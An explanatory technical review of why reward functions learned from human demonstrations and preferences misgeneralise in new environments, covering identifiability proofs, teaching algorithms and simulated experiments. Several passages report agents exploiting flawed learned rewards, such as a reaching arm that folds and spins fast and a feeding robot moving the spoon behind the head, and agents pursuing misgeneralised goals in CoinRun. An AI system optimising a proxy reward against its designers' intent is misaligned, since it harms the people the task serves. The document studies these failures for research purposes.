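# Why reward functions learned from demonstrations fail in new environments, and whether inferring human intent helps

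## Rewards learned from demonstrations and the two ways they fail

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. A person demonstrates a task, usually a few times, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. This function scores situations by how much the person seems to want them. A robot can then plan for the highest score in environments where it has seen no demonstrations, but the score often no longer matches what the person wants once the environment changes.

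The robotics paper *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm across a table with a full cup of coffee, steering it wide around an open laptop. The robot may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant something closer to "keep liquids away from electronics". Both rules produce the same motion when the robot carries a full cup near a laptop, so nobody watching could tell which one it has learned. A robot that learned "avoid laptops" may carry the cup straight over a phone, and it makes a pointless detour around a laptop when carrying a dry sponge.

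### How a reward comes out of demonstrations

Researchers usually describe the robot's world as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (where the arm, the cup, the laptop and the person are), actions (what the robot can do next), dynamics (how likely each next state is after an action) and a reward, which assigns a number to each state. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the person produced. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy collects the most reward on average. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward and an algorithm finds the policy, whereas an IRL algorithm has to infer the reward from demonstrations.

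The reward normally depends on features, meaning measured properties such as the distance from cup to laptop or the tilt of the cup. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features, and that is still a common choice. Write Φ(ξ) for the features of a trajectory ξ, added up over its states, and w for the weights:

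$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

A large positive weight on distance from the laptop means the robot gets more reward for staying farther from the laptop. Learning the reward means finding the weights w.

People are imperfect demonstrators, so it would be a mistake to demand a w that makes every demonstration exactly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a probability model instead. Where actions have predictable results, it is

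$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{Z(w)}$$

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The formula follows from a principle of not assuming more than the data require: of all the distributions over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrations, it is the one that shows no further preferences. The learner adjusts w to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each step moves w in proportion to the gap between the demonstrated features and the features the model currently expects, and the fitting stops when the gap closes. Ziebart and colleagues applied this to the GPS traces of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, over 100,000 miles of driving, and recovered how much the drivers disliked various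 kinds of road and turn.

They also point out that once the features match, the learner does as well as the demonstrator whatever the demonstrator's true weights were. This is reassuring on the roads that supplied the data, but it also means the learner can match the demonstrator without finding the right weights. Suppose the laptop is the only electronic device in every training scene. Then "distance from the laptop" and "distance from the nearest electronic device" are equal on every trajectory, and only the sum of their two weights enters the formula. A hundred more demonstrations at the same table would not help determine how that sum is split between them.

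Demonstrations take effort, so many systems ask for comparisons: a person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. The usual model of that choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that the person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A is

$$P(A \prec B) = \frac{\exp(R(B))}{\exp(R(A)) + \exp(R(B))}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two options. Only the difference between their rewards matters, and *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) notes that each answer carries at most one bit of information. The same ambiguity remains, because if two features change together in every pair, the person's choices can't show how much each one matters.

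### Why infer a reward at all

Copying the person's actions directly, known as behavioural cloning, would be simpler. But a robot that has copied a swing to the left from a given position will still swing left after someone moves the laptop to the left-hand side. A reward for distance from the laptop still scores routes sensibly after the move, and a planner can use those scores to find a new route.

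The old argument for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that a reward can transfer to new environments more readily than a copied policy. Ng and Russell, who wrote the early paper *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adds that goals can be much simpler than the means of reaching them. In its example, taken from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor to a strange city cannot predict which turns a friend will take on the drive to the airport, but can predict that the friend will end up there. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) still makes much the same argument,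 contrasting a cloned policy, which depends on the dynamics it came from, with a reward that can "in principle" transfer to different dynamics.

One obstacle to transferring a learned reward is what Ng and Russell called degeneracy. A large set of rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, makes the observed behaviour optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how people act, nobody can guarantee robust transfer to different dynamics. The reward must also cover any new states that new objects introduce. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment probably makes a learned policy unusable, whereas a learned reward likely "simply needs to be extended" to the new states. This is optimistic about how easily a reward can be extended.

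### The wrong reason, and no reason at all

Amin and colleagues separate two ways in which a learned reward breaks down in a new scene.

One failure is reward misidentification, in which several reasons could explain the data and the learner settles on the wrong one, as with "avoid laptops". Hwang and colleagues list what a robot could infer from a single demonstration with a coffee mug: stay close to the human, avoid the laptop, do both, or move in curves. Michaud and colleagues describe a program that learns to drive from watching people. The brake light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program learns to reward braking when the light is on. This correlation is spurious because the light is not why anyone brakes.

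Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, describe a case where the true reward depends on a feature z₁ and not on z₂, but the two are highly correlated in the training data. A learner that only minimises prediction error may then learn a reward that depends on z₂. They call this reward confusion; Amin and colleagues call it reward misspecification. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give the most useful definition because it can be tested. A reward is misidentified if it has low error on held-out data but leads to poor behaviour, as judged by the true reward, when an agent optimises it. Engineers normally catch a bad model by checking it on held-out data, but that check fails here because the held-out data contain the same correlation as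 the training data.

The other failure is misgeneralisation on unseen inputs. The learned reward scores everything in the training scenes for the right reason, but the demonstrations don't determine its value for something new. Amin and colleagues imagine a person who shows a robot how to pack a bag for an art class by putting in a paintbrush. Later there is modelling clay on the table, which the person would also want packed. No demonstration involved clay, so nothing in the fitting pushed its score up or down, and the score depends on how the function happens to extend beyond its data. It could be high, in which case the robot would pack the clay by luck.

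The two failures need different fixes. A robot that has learned the wrong reason needs training scenes in which the candidate reasons predict different choices, such as a table with a phone and no laptop. If the learned reward gives a new object an arbitrary value, the robot needs some way of relating that object to the old ones, and more examples of paintbrushes won't provide it. In practice, the two failures can be hard to tell apart. A robot that leaves the clay behind when packing for art class may have learned "pack paintbrushes", or it may have learned something sensible about paintbrushes that gives clay an arbitrary value. The robot's behavior is the same in both cases, and Amin and colleagues use the paintbrush example to illustrate both.

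The definition from Tien and colleagues is based on behaviour, which matters because a learned reward can be wrong without doing harm. Michaud and colleagues fitted a reward function on a small grid where an agent earns 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. The function instead learned to output 1 when no goal block was visible. On a grid with two goal blocks, one stayed in view after the agent covered the other, and the outputs were wrong everywhere. Policies trained on those outputs still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, apparently because reaching a goal still scored slightly higher than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues note that such policies would no longer do well in a world containing an object that deletes the goal blocks.

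### Where unfamiliar states come from

Both failures require a distribution shift, a difference between the states in the training data and the states the robot meets later. The shift can come from a change in the environment, such as a new object, a new layout or a heavier cup. Less obviously, it can come from the robot's own optimisation. Demonstrations cover what people do, but a planner searches everything the robot *could* do and picks whatever scores highest. If some odd motion has an inflated score, the planner is likely to find it. For example, a person carrying a cup makes a modest detour around a laptop, but a robot that maximises distance from the laptop might hold the cup out past the edge of the table.

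Tien and colleagues found an example in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Most of the training trajectories approach the mouth from the front, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth shrinks along with the actual distance. The learned reward came to depend on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Neither the patient nor the spoon had changed since training, so this failure can occur even when a robot stays in the environment where it learned.

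Chen and colleagues' benchmark tests the two causes separately. In three of its six small grid tasks, the training and test environments are identical. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. On runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, so a reward for calm water fits the data, but an agent can earn that reward by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the environment changes between training and testing. For instance, the goal is usually in one particular cell during training but can be in other cells during testing.

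### When the reward was right all along

People easily confuse these failures with goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the trained policy pursues something else. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, then tested it with the coin in other places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent did little better than a baseline that only cycled at random through rightward moves, getting the coin in 59.13% of levels against the baseline's 55.50%. That gap may only reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

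The agent's own behaviour can also cause this failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in 25-step episodes to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields gave no reward but protected the agent, and monsters were nearly always around, so it learned to pick up shields. In longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

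Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation with the problem of unidentifiable rewards in IRL. In CoinRun, "go right" and "get the coin" lead to the same behaviour on every training level, just as the two rules about the laptop do at every training table. More varied training helps in CoinRun because the agent is still rewarded for getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. More varied training doesn't help a robot whose learned reward is "avoid laptops", because retraining it on new tables makes it better at avoiding laptops. Both failures can also occur together, since a policy can misgeneralise from a reward that was already wrong.

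### What "intent" means

One proposed remedy is to use the person's intent to extend a reward to new scenes. Intent here means the reason for the behaviour, stated generally enough to apply to scenes nobody has demonstrated, such as "keep liquids away from electronics" rather than "pass to the left of that grey thing".

The same demonstration can fit intents at several levels of abstraction. The person with the coffee cup may have meant "keep coffee off this laptop", "keep liquids away from electronics", "don't damage anything expensive", or "don't spill". All of these explain the detour, but they differ on whether the cup should also avoid a paper notebook. Amin and colleagues give a similar example for the art class, where "pack art supplies" would add clay and a sketchbook to the paintbrush, while "set aside painting supplies" would add an easel and watercolours but not clay. Their method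 asks a language model to name the intent, and they list as a limitation that the model may vary the level of abstraction unpredictably. An inferred intent is therefore a further guess from the same handful of demonstrations, narrowed by common sense. Common sense may help a lot, since most people would guess "liquids and electronics" at once, but it can also lead to a reason broader or narrower than the one the person had.

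## What proofs say about rewards inferred from a limited set of environments

A language model that names an intent picks one of many explanations that fit the same demonstrations. If the robot's designers have already chosen its features, researchers can use mathematics to describe the full set of explanations exactly and show which ones lead to bad choices in a new scene.

### The rewards that fit the feedback

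Suppose a person prefers trajectory ξ⁺ to trajectory ξ⁻. If the person's reward is w · Φ(ξ), the preferred trajectory must score at least as high as the other. Write ΔΦ for the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the rejected one, and the preference becomes

$$w \cdot \Delta\Phi \ge 0$$

The feasible reward set contains every w that satisfies this inequality for every ΔΦ in the feedback. Each new inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and removes one side. This assumes the person makes no mistakes. Under the probability models of the previous section, the removed weights would be unlikely rather than impossible, but the geometry is easier to see without noise.

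The reward for the robot with the coffee cup can be written with two features. Feature 1 counts the steps it spends with liquid near electronics, and feature 2 counts the steps it spends near a laptop. A detour has a reward of −2. The person cares only about liquid near electronics, so the true weights are (−1, 0). In every training scene, the cup is full, the only device is a laptop, and the direct path runs past it for five steps, so the direct path always has features (5, 5). The person takes the detour, which implies that −2 ≥ 5w₁ + 5w₂, or w₁ + w₂ ≤ −0.4. This limits the sum of the weights but doesn't determine how that sum is divided between them.

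Here are four sets of weights that all satisfy it, tried first on the training tables and then in two new scenes. The numbers are scores for the direct path. The detour always scores −2, and the robot takes whichever path scores higher.

| Weights | Training table (5, 5) | Empty cup past a laptop (0, 5) | Full cup past a phone (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), the true weights | −5, detour | 0, direct | −5, detour |
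| (0, −1) | −5, detour | −5, detour (wrong) | 0, direct (wrong) |
| (1, −2) | −5, detour | −10, detour (wrong) | 5, direct (wrong) |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −5, detour | −2.5, detour (wrong) | −2.5, detour |

All four give each training trajectory the same score. With the weights (0, −1), which mean "avoid laptops", the robot loses 2 points by taking an unnecessary detour with the empty cup. It also carries the full cup past the phone, for a true score of −5, when the detour would have scored −2. Its regret with the full cup, which is the true reward it loses by acting on the learned reward, is 3.

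A standard learner would probably end up at the last row. The two features are always equal here, so maximum-entropy fitting adjusts both weights by the same amount at every step. If both weights start at zero, they stay equal.

The robot doesn't need the exact weights, though. Among weights that add up to −1, it chooses correctly in both new scenes whenever w₁ is −0.6 or lower. One extra demonstration would guarantee this. If the person carries an empty cup straight past a laptop, w₂ must be at least −0.4, which rules out all three wrong rows. A demonstration with a full cup and a phone helps less, because it only requires w₁ ≤ −0.4, which still allows the weights (−0.5, −0.5). Robot experiments that edit a training scene to break a correlation rely on this reasoning, which also shows that the choice of edit matters.

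### More feedback from the same place

Collecting more demonstrations at the original tables would not change this. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. The span of environment A consists of every feature difference that two possible trajectories in A can produce, together with everything obtainable by scaling and adding those differences. Theorem 1 states that if environment B allows a feature difference outside the span of A, then some wrong w satisfies every inequality that A could yield but violates at least one from B. This holds even if the person in A gives unlimited feedback of every kind and never makes a mistake.

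The proof constructs the wrong reward by adding a multiple of a direction u to the true weights. Because some feature differences in B lie outside the span of those in A, u can be chosen at right angles to every feature difference in A but not to every one in B. The added term then contributes zero to every reward difference in A, so it changes no ranking there, but a large enough multiple reverses a ranking in B.

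For the coffee cup, the two counts are equal on every training trajectory, so u = (1, −1) works. Adding εu to the true weights gives (−1 + ε, −ε). Setting ε to 1, 2 and 0.5 produces the three wrong rows of the table.

The theorem proves that a bad reward exists, but a given learner may not choose it. Even with that reward, the robot may still behave well in B, because the misranked pair of trajectories needn't include the best one. In the cup example, both new choices are correct for any ε below 0.4.

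The layout of a single environment strongly affects how much ambiguity it leaves about the reward. Larian and colleagues compare two small grid worlds with the same two features and the same true reward but different arrangements of cells. Every reward that fits the optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits the optimal behaviour in the second, but not the reverse, so only demonstrations in the first guarantee a reward that works in both. They then sampled 200 six-cell layouts. Some narrowed the possible reward weights to a thin wedge. Others left a wide region, typically when one kind of cell filled most of the grid, so that good and bad routes had similar features.

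### Demonstrations against comparisons

A demonstration ranks one trajectory above every alternative from the same starting point, so it supplies many inequalities at once. But they all involve the best trajectory, so they don't show which of two bad trajectories is worse. A comparison supplies only one inequality, but it can be between any two trajectories. With unlimited comparison questions, a person can rank everything the robot could do.

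For the training tables, the demonstration showed that one detour beats the direct path, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ −0.4. If the person also says that a clumsy route with two detours, which scores −4, is better than the direct path, which scores −5, the bound tightens to w₁ + w₂ ≤ −0.8. No demonstration would have revealed the tighter bound, because the person would never choose either route. The robot still learns nothing about how the sum is split between w₁ and w₂.

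Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in one environment, comparisons leave a smaller feasible set than demonstrations do. Comparisons also leave a smaller set than corrections, where the person improves on a route the robot has taken, and emergency stops, where the person halts the robot partway. Their claim that the set is *strictly* smaller depends on an assumption in the appendix that some comparison carries information the other kind of feedback doesn't imply. This is close to assuming the conclusion, though the assumption seems mild.

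The order changes when there are few queries. An experiment in a small grid world with two features measured the share of possible weights that remained feasible after 1 to 20 random queries, repeating each measurement 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every number of queries, and a single demonstration was enough to make it very small. Comparisons came close only from about 15 queries onwards. The appendix describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the number of queries grows, but its measurements stop before that happens. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with a much larger share still feasible. An emergency stop compares a halted route with its continuation, so it can constrain only features that the route encounters.

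### Choosing where to teach

If environments differ in what they can reveal, a teacher should choose them deliberately. Larian and colleagues' algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), does this in two passes. It starts with a list of every distinct inequality that any feedback in any training environment could supply. The first pass repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most uncovered inequalities, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. The second pass selects demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback from those environments, each time picking the item that covers the most remaining inequalities. A standard IRL method then fits a reward to the selected feedback.

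They tested it on 50 grid worlds of 6 × 6 cells, and on 50 layouts of a navigation task where the agent must reach a goal without touching lava. The 50 environments in each domain shared one true reward, and 10 of them were not used for teaching. They ran the procedure 10 times with different random seeds, and compared the method with a baseline that drew the same amount of feedback uniformly at random across the training environments.

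In the grid worlds, rewards taught by HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out environments for every kind of feedback, while the random baseline had substantially more. In the lava task, HSCOT's held-out regret was close to zero, although a map of regret across all 50 lava layouts shows an average of 0.188 for rewards taught through emergency stops. The baseline results also make feedback types harder to rank. When Larian and colleagues drew the queries at random in the lava task, emergency stops beat comparisons, because people stop an agent just before it enters lava, while two random routes rarely differ in whether they touch it.

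Larian and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing environments well is critical. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of that choice, because HSCOT selects both the environments and the feedback within them, while the baseline selects neither. The number of environments can't explain the gap, since HSCOT used fewer on average than the baseline (4.3 versus 5.2) with demonstrations in the grid worlds.

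The larger caveat is that HSCOT's teacher must already know the true reward to list the correct inequalities, so the experiment shows how little feedback would suffice if it were selected ideally. A person who could write down the true weights would not need to demonstrate anything. The held-out environments also came from the same generator as the training ones and had the same features, so the experiment tests only new arrangements of those features.

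### Rewards that absorb their old surroundings

Correlated features are one source of ambiguity about the reward. The reward is also ambiguous even when every feature is distinct, because an agent's behaviour depends on both the reward it gets now and the reward it expects later.

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, such as a small payment for getting closer to the goal. Some of these backfire: an agent that earns a point for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back can collect points forever by pacing to and fro. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that don't come from a potential. A potential is a function h that assigns a number to each state, and the safe bonus is the change in that number over a step:

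$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and γ the discount factor, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted bonuses are added up along a trajectory, each h(s′) term cancels the −h(s) term of the following step, and over an endless trajectory only −h of the starting state remains. The total reward of every trajectory from the same start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best trajectory stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other change except rescaling is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

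A designer can use this result to identify which bonuses are harmless. But no demonstration can help someone inferring the reward from an expert's behavior distinguish R from R′, because the expert would behave identically under both.

This matters because the shaped reward may become harmful in a new environment, as *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains. Many learned rewards depend on the current state and action, but not the next state, s′. Such a reward can include the shaping bonus only by replacing s′ with the state that the action led to during training.

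Suppose a robot at a doorway can turn left into a corridor or right into a storeroom. The corridor has a potential of 10, everything else has a potential of zero, and there is no discounting. The learned reward then includes +10 for turning left at the doorway and −10 for leaving the corridor, which cancel in the training building. Now the robot moves to a building where the two rooms are swapped. Turning left still earns 10 but leads into the storeroom, while turning right leads into the corridor, where the robot loses 10 when it leaves. The learned reward therefore favors the storeroom by 20 points, even though nobody had that preference.

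Letting the reward also depend on the next state would fix the doorway problem, since the +10 would then move with the corridor. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), defines a family of changes to such rewards that keep the average over next states fixed. These changes can assign any value to a transition that cannot happen. If a locked door made the step from hall to laboratory impossible in training, the learned reward for that step is arbitrary and can affect the agent's behaviour once the door is unlocked.

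Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom a single environment leaves. They assume an expert who chooses better actions more often but gives every action some chance, with a known number λ setting the degree of randomness. They also suppose that the learner knows the expert's policy π perfectly. Write T for the probability of each next state. Then for *any* function v of the state, the reward

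$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed policy, and every reward that produces it has this form. The function v turns out to be the total reward the expert expects from each state onwards, and the observed behaviour says nothing about it. In a grid of 100 cells with four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy settles 300 of them and leaves 100 free.

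The formula includes the old dynamics T. Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π, which scores each action by how often the expert took it. A robot that optimises this reward copies the expert's original behaviour, even in a new building where the expert would act differently.

### Letting the reward depend on the state alone

One remedy is to learn a reward that depends only on the state, not on the action. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour, then the learned reward leads to the right policy under any dynamics. It differs from the true reward only by a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of action. They also prove the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

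Two rewards that explain the same behaviour can differ only by a shaping term, which here is the discounted average of some function f over the next states, minus f at the current state. The next states depend on the action, so if neither reward does, the average of f must be the same whichever action the agent takes. Fu and colleagues infer that all the states reachable in one step from a given state have the same value of f. If these equalities link every state, f is constant everywhere.

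Fu and colleagues call this last condition decomposability. It fails, for example, for a robot that must alternate between kitchen and hall at every step. If we add c to the reward in the kitchen and subtract c/γ in the hall, the two changes cancel out, no matter what the robot does. The condition would hold if the robot could stand still for a step.

Cao and colleagues found the condition imprecise about actions and, on some readings, too weak. If an agent has only one available action, its behavior reveals nothing about its reward, however well connected its states are. Their corrected version also requires that either each action has only one possible outcome, or every state offers at least as many independent actions as possible next states. With that addition, decomposability is both necessary and sufficient.

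This guarantee doesn't contradict *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which found that nobody can guarantee robust transfer for a wide class of models, because Fu and colleagues rule out every action-dependent reward before the learning starts. The restricted form did better in their retraining experiments, but a reward over states alone can't express some preferences, such as how hard the robot should grip the cup when the state doesn't record the grip. The restriction also doesn't solve the laptop problem, because "near a laptop" and "liquid near electronics" are both properties of the state.

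### Watching the same goal in several environments

The other remedy is to observe people pursuing the same goal under different conditions. Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough. The formula above holds in each environment with different dynamics and a different unknown v, but the same reward. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives a system of linear equations in the two unknown functions. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. The difference may be in the dynamics or the discount factor, so observing a patient expert and an impatient one in the same building may also be enough.

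Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. For environment i and each action, multiply the matrix of transition probabilities by the discount factor γᵢ and subtract the result from the identity matrix. Stack these matrices, one per action, into a single tall matrix Dᵢ. With n states, experts in two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if D₁ and D₂, set side by side, satisfy

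$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,D_1 \;\; D_2\,] = 2n - 1$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. The required rank is 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns, because one constant cannot be determined from behaviour. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. Two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often the agent slipped also had the required rank.

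Rewards are easier to identify in random environments than in many real ones, which often contain exogenous variables. The next value of such a variable depends only on its current one, as with the weather or the general state of a market. Rolland and colleagues prove that if an environment contains an exogenous variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. For example, a bonus for windy days changes the reward, but no action can affect the wind, so the bonus never changes what anyone does.

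The same example shows why failing to identify the reward may be harmless. A robot whose inferred reward wrongly favors wind still behaves well as long as it can't control the wind. A designer usually needs only that every reward compatible with the old environments leads to the right policy in the new one. Rolland and colleagues also show that this holds exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would narrow down the reward no further. Otherwise, some reward that fits the old environments leads to a suboptimal policy in the new one.

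They tried this on a grid with wind, where a gust pushes the agent one extra cell and the environments differ in how often each wind direction occurs. The reward was never identifiable, but after experts in four environments, further experts added nothing, and a reward fitted to those four produced the optimal policy under wind patterns not used in the fitting. They conjecture that four reflects the number of wind directions. The result was similar in an economic model where a firm decides how much to invest while facing outside shocks to its productivity. Two environments with small shocks gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed for identification, yet the recovered reward still passed the transfer test for an environment with much larger shocks.

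A reward is easier to identify when the learner knows its features in advance. When Rolland and colleagues told the learner that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), it could identify the weights exactly from the same two environments. It had to find three weights instead of thousands of values. But the learner had been given the right three quantities, and the laptop example shows that two features can still be inseparable if the environments never vary them independently.

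In practice, the dynamics have to be estimated from data, and small errors can easily change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version of the rank test, with a margin that grows with the estimation error. Cao and colleagues similarly note that two environments that barely differ may satisfy the theorem but still produce equations so sensitive to error that ordinary noise makes the inferred reward unreliable.

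### When ambiguity is tolerable

Skalse and colleagues offer a general way to decide whether ambiguity matters. The data are sufficient if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also produce the same result in the intended use, such as the same policy in a particular office. At the training tables, (−1, 0) and (0, −1) produce the same data and the same behaviour, so the ambiguity doesn't affect how a robot behaves if it stays at those tables. If a phone is on the table, the same two rewards lead to different behaviour, so the data are no longer sufficient.

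They also prove that if two rewards produce the same demonstrations, any statistic, summary or model derived from those demonstrations alone will also be the same. No algorithm can therefore recover the split between w₁ and w₂ from the training tables alone. An algorithm can choose a split, for instance by preferring small weights, but that preference comes from its designer. Settling the question requires evidence from another environment or knowledge from outside the demonstrations. Inferring the person's intent is an attempt to supply that outside knowledge.

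### Small errors in training, large losses in use

The wrong rewards discussed so far fit the training data perfectly. Real learners tolerate some error, and simple arithmetic shows that even a very small error does not guarantee a small loss.

Suppose that in one of a thousand training trajectories, someone carries a full cup past a phone, and the rest come from the usual tables. The weights (0, −1) score that trajectory 0 instead of its true −5 and score the others correctly, so their average error is 0.005, which most engineers would accept. But in an office where every desk has a phone, a robot using these weights loses 3 points on every trip.

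Optimisation can make the outcome far worse. The weights (1, −2) add a point for every step with liquid near a phone, so a planner free to choose any route can score higher than it would by walking past. Holding the cup next to the phone for 50 steps scores 50 under these weights, but the true score is −50, compared with −2 for the detour. No demonstrator did this, so the training error doesn't reflect it.

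A bound makes the general point. Let ε be the average absolute error of the learned reward over the training trajectories. Let ξ* be the trajectory that is truly best and ξ̂ the one the learned reward ranks highest, and let p be the smaller of the probabilities with which these two appear in the training data. If they are different trajectories, then

$$R(\xi^*) - R(\hat\xi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

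This follows because the learned reward ranks ξ̂ at least as high as ξ*, so the true loss can't exceed the sum of the two scoring errors. Those errors can't exceed ε/p, because the average would then be above ε. The bound is useful when p is fairly large, but when the planner finds something that almost never occurs in the data, p is close to zero and the bound allows almost any loss.

Demonstrations consist mostly of good behaviour, so they include few of the trajectories that it is most important to score low. Held-out data from the same source have the same gap, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem.

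### What the theorems take for granted

Most of these results rest on unrealistic assumptions about the demonstrator. Larian and colleagues assume an expert who never errs. Both Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues assume an expert who errs according to a precise formula that the learner knows. Rolland and colleagues concede that people don't follow this formula. They extend their results to a broader family of formulas, but leave open whether any of these describes people better.

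The assumptions about what stays fixed matter more for a robot that meets new objects. Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues compare environments that have the same states but differ in how actions move between them. This covers a slippery floor, but not a phone that has never been on the table. Larian and colleagues allow the states to change if a shared, known set of features describes them all.

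The coffee example relied on that condition. Feature 1 counted the phone as electronics before the robot had ever seen one, because somebody had built that knowledge in. Without feature 1, the only feature left is the count of steps near a laptop. The training tables can then determine its weight exactly, at −1, which leaves no ambiguity to detect with any theorem. But a full cup passing a phone has a feature count of zero, so the direct path scores 0, the detour scores −2, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone.

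## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Proving that a wrong reward fits the training data doesn't show whether an ordinary learner will learn that reward, or how badly a robot using it will behave. Experiments with real people can't easily show this either, because nobody can write down exactly what a person wants and compare it with what the robot learned.

Many researchers therefore write the true reward themselves, generate the data that a person with that reward might produce, and give the learner only the data. The learner fits a reward to the data, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the fitted reward, and the researchers score that policy on the true reward.

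### Accurate on held-out data, wrong when optimised

Tien and colleagues used this design in 2022 on several simulated tasks, including an arm that reaches for a target, the feeding robot, and a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward, then replaced varying fractions of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. In every pair of the resulting trajectories, they labelled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. They trained a small neural network to predict these labels under the Bradley-Terry model, then trained a policy for a million steps using the network's output as the reward.

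The largest dataset had 52,326 pairs, but these were all the possible pairs of only 324 trajectories (324 × 323 / 2), so the behaviour in it was much less varied than you would expect from the number of labels. The held-out test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The results below are averages over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
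|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Overfitting can't explain this, because accuracy was about the same on the training pairs and the held-out pairs. The reinforcement learning algorithm didn't fail either. On the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. Under the true reward the order reversed, with scores of −42.7 and −5.6. The algorithm had found a behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward, in which the arm folded up and spun very fast.

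The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the effort the arm uses. But in the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 points per step and each metre from the target subtracts 1 point. An arm moving at a speed of 2 gains 0.02 points per step, which rarely changes how two trajectories rank. At a speed of 200 it gains 2 points, more than it loses by staying a metre from the target. The learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below a reaching one, but the training data included no trajectories in which a folded arm spun at full speed.

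The scratching robot's learned reward put too much weight on the commands to two joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while staying near the itch.

More data raised the success rate on feeding from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set. It barely helped with reaching (4.0%, 5.3% and 10.0% for the same three amounts) or scratching (0%, 0.3% and 1.3%).

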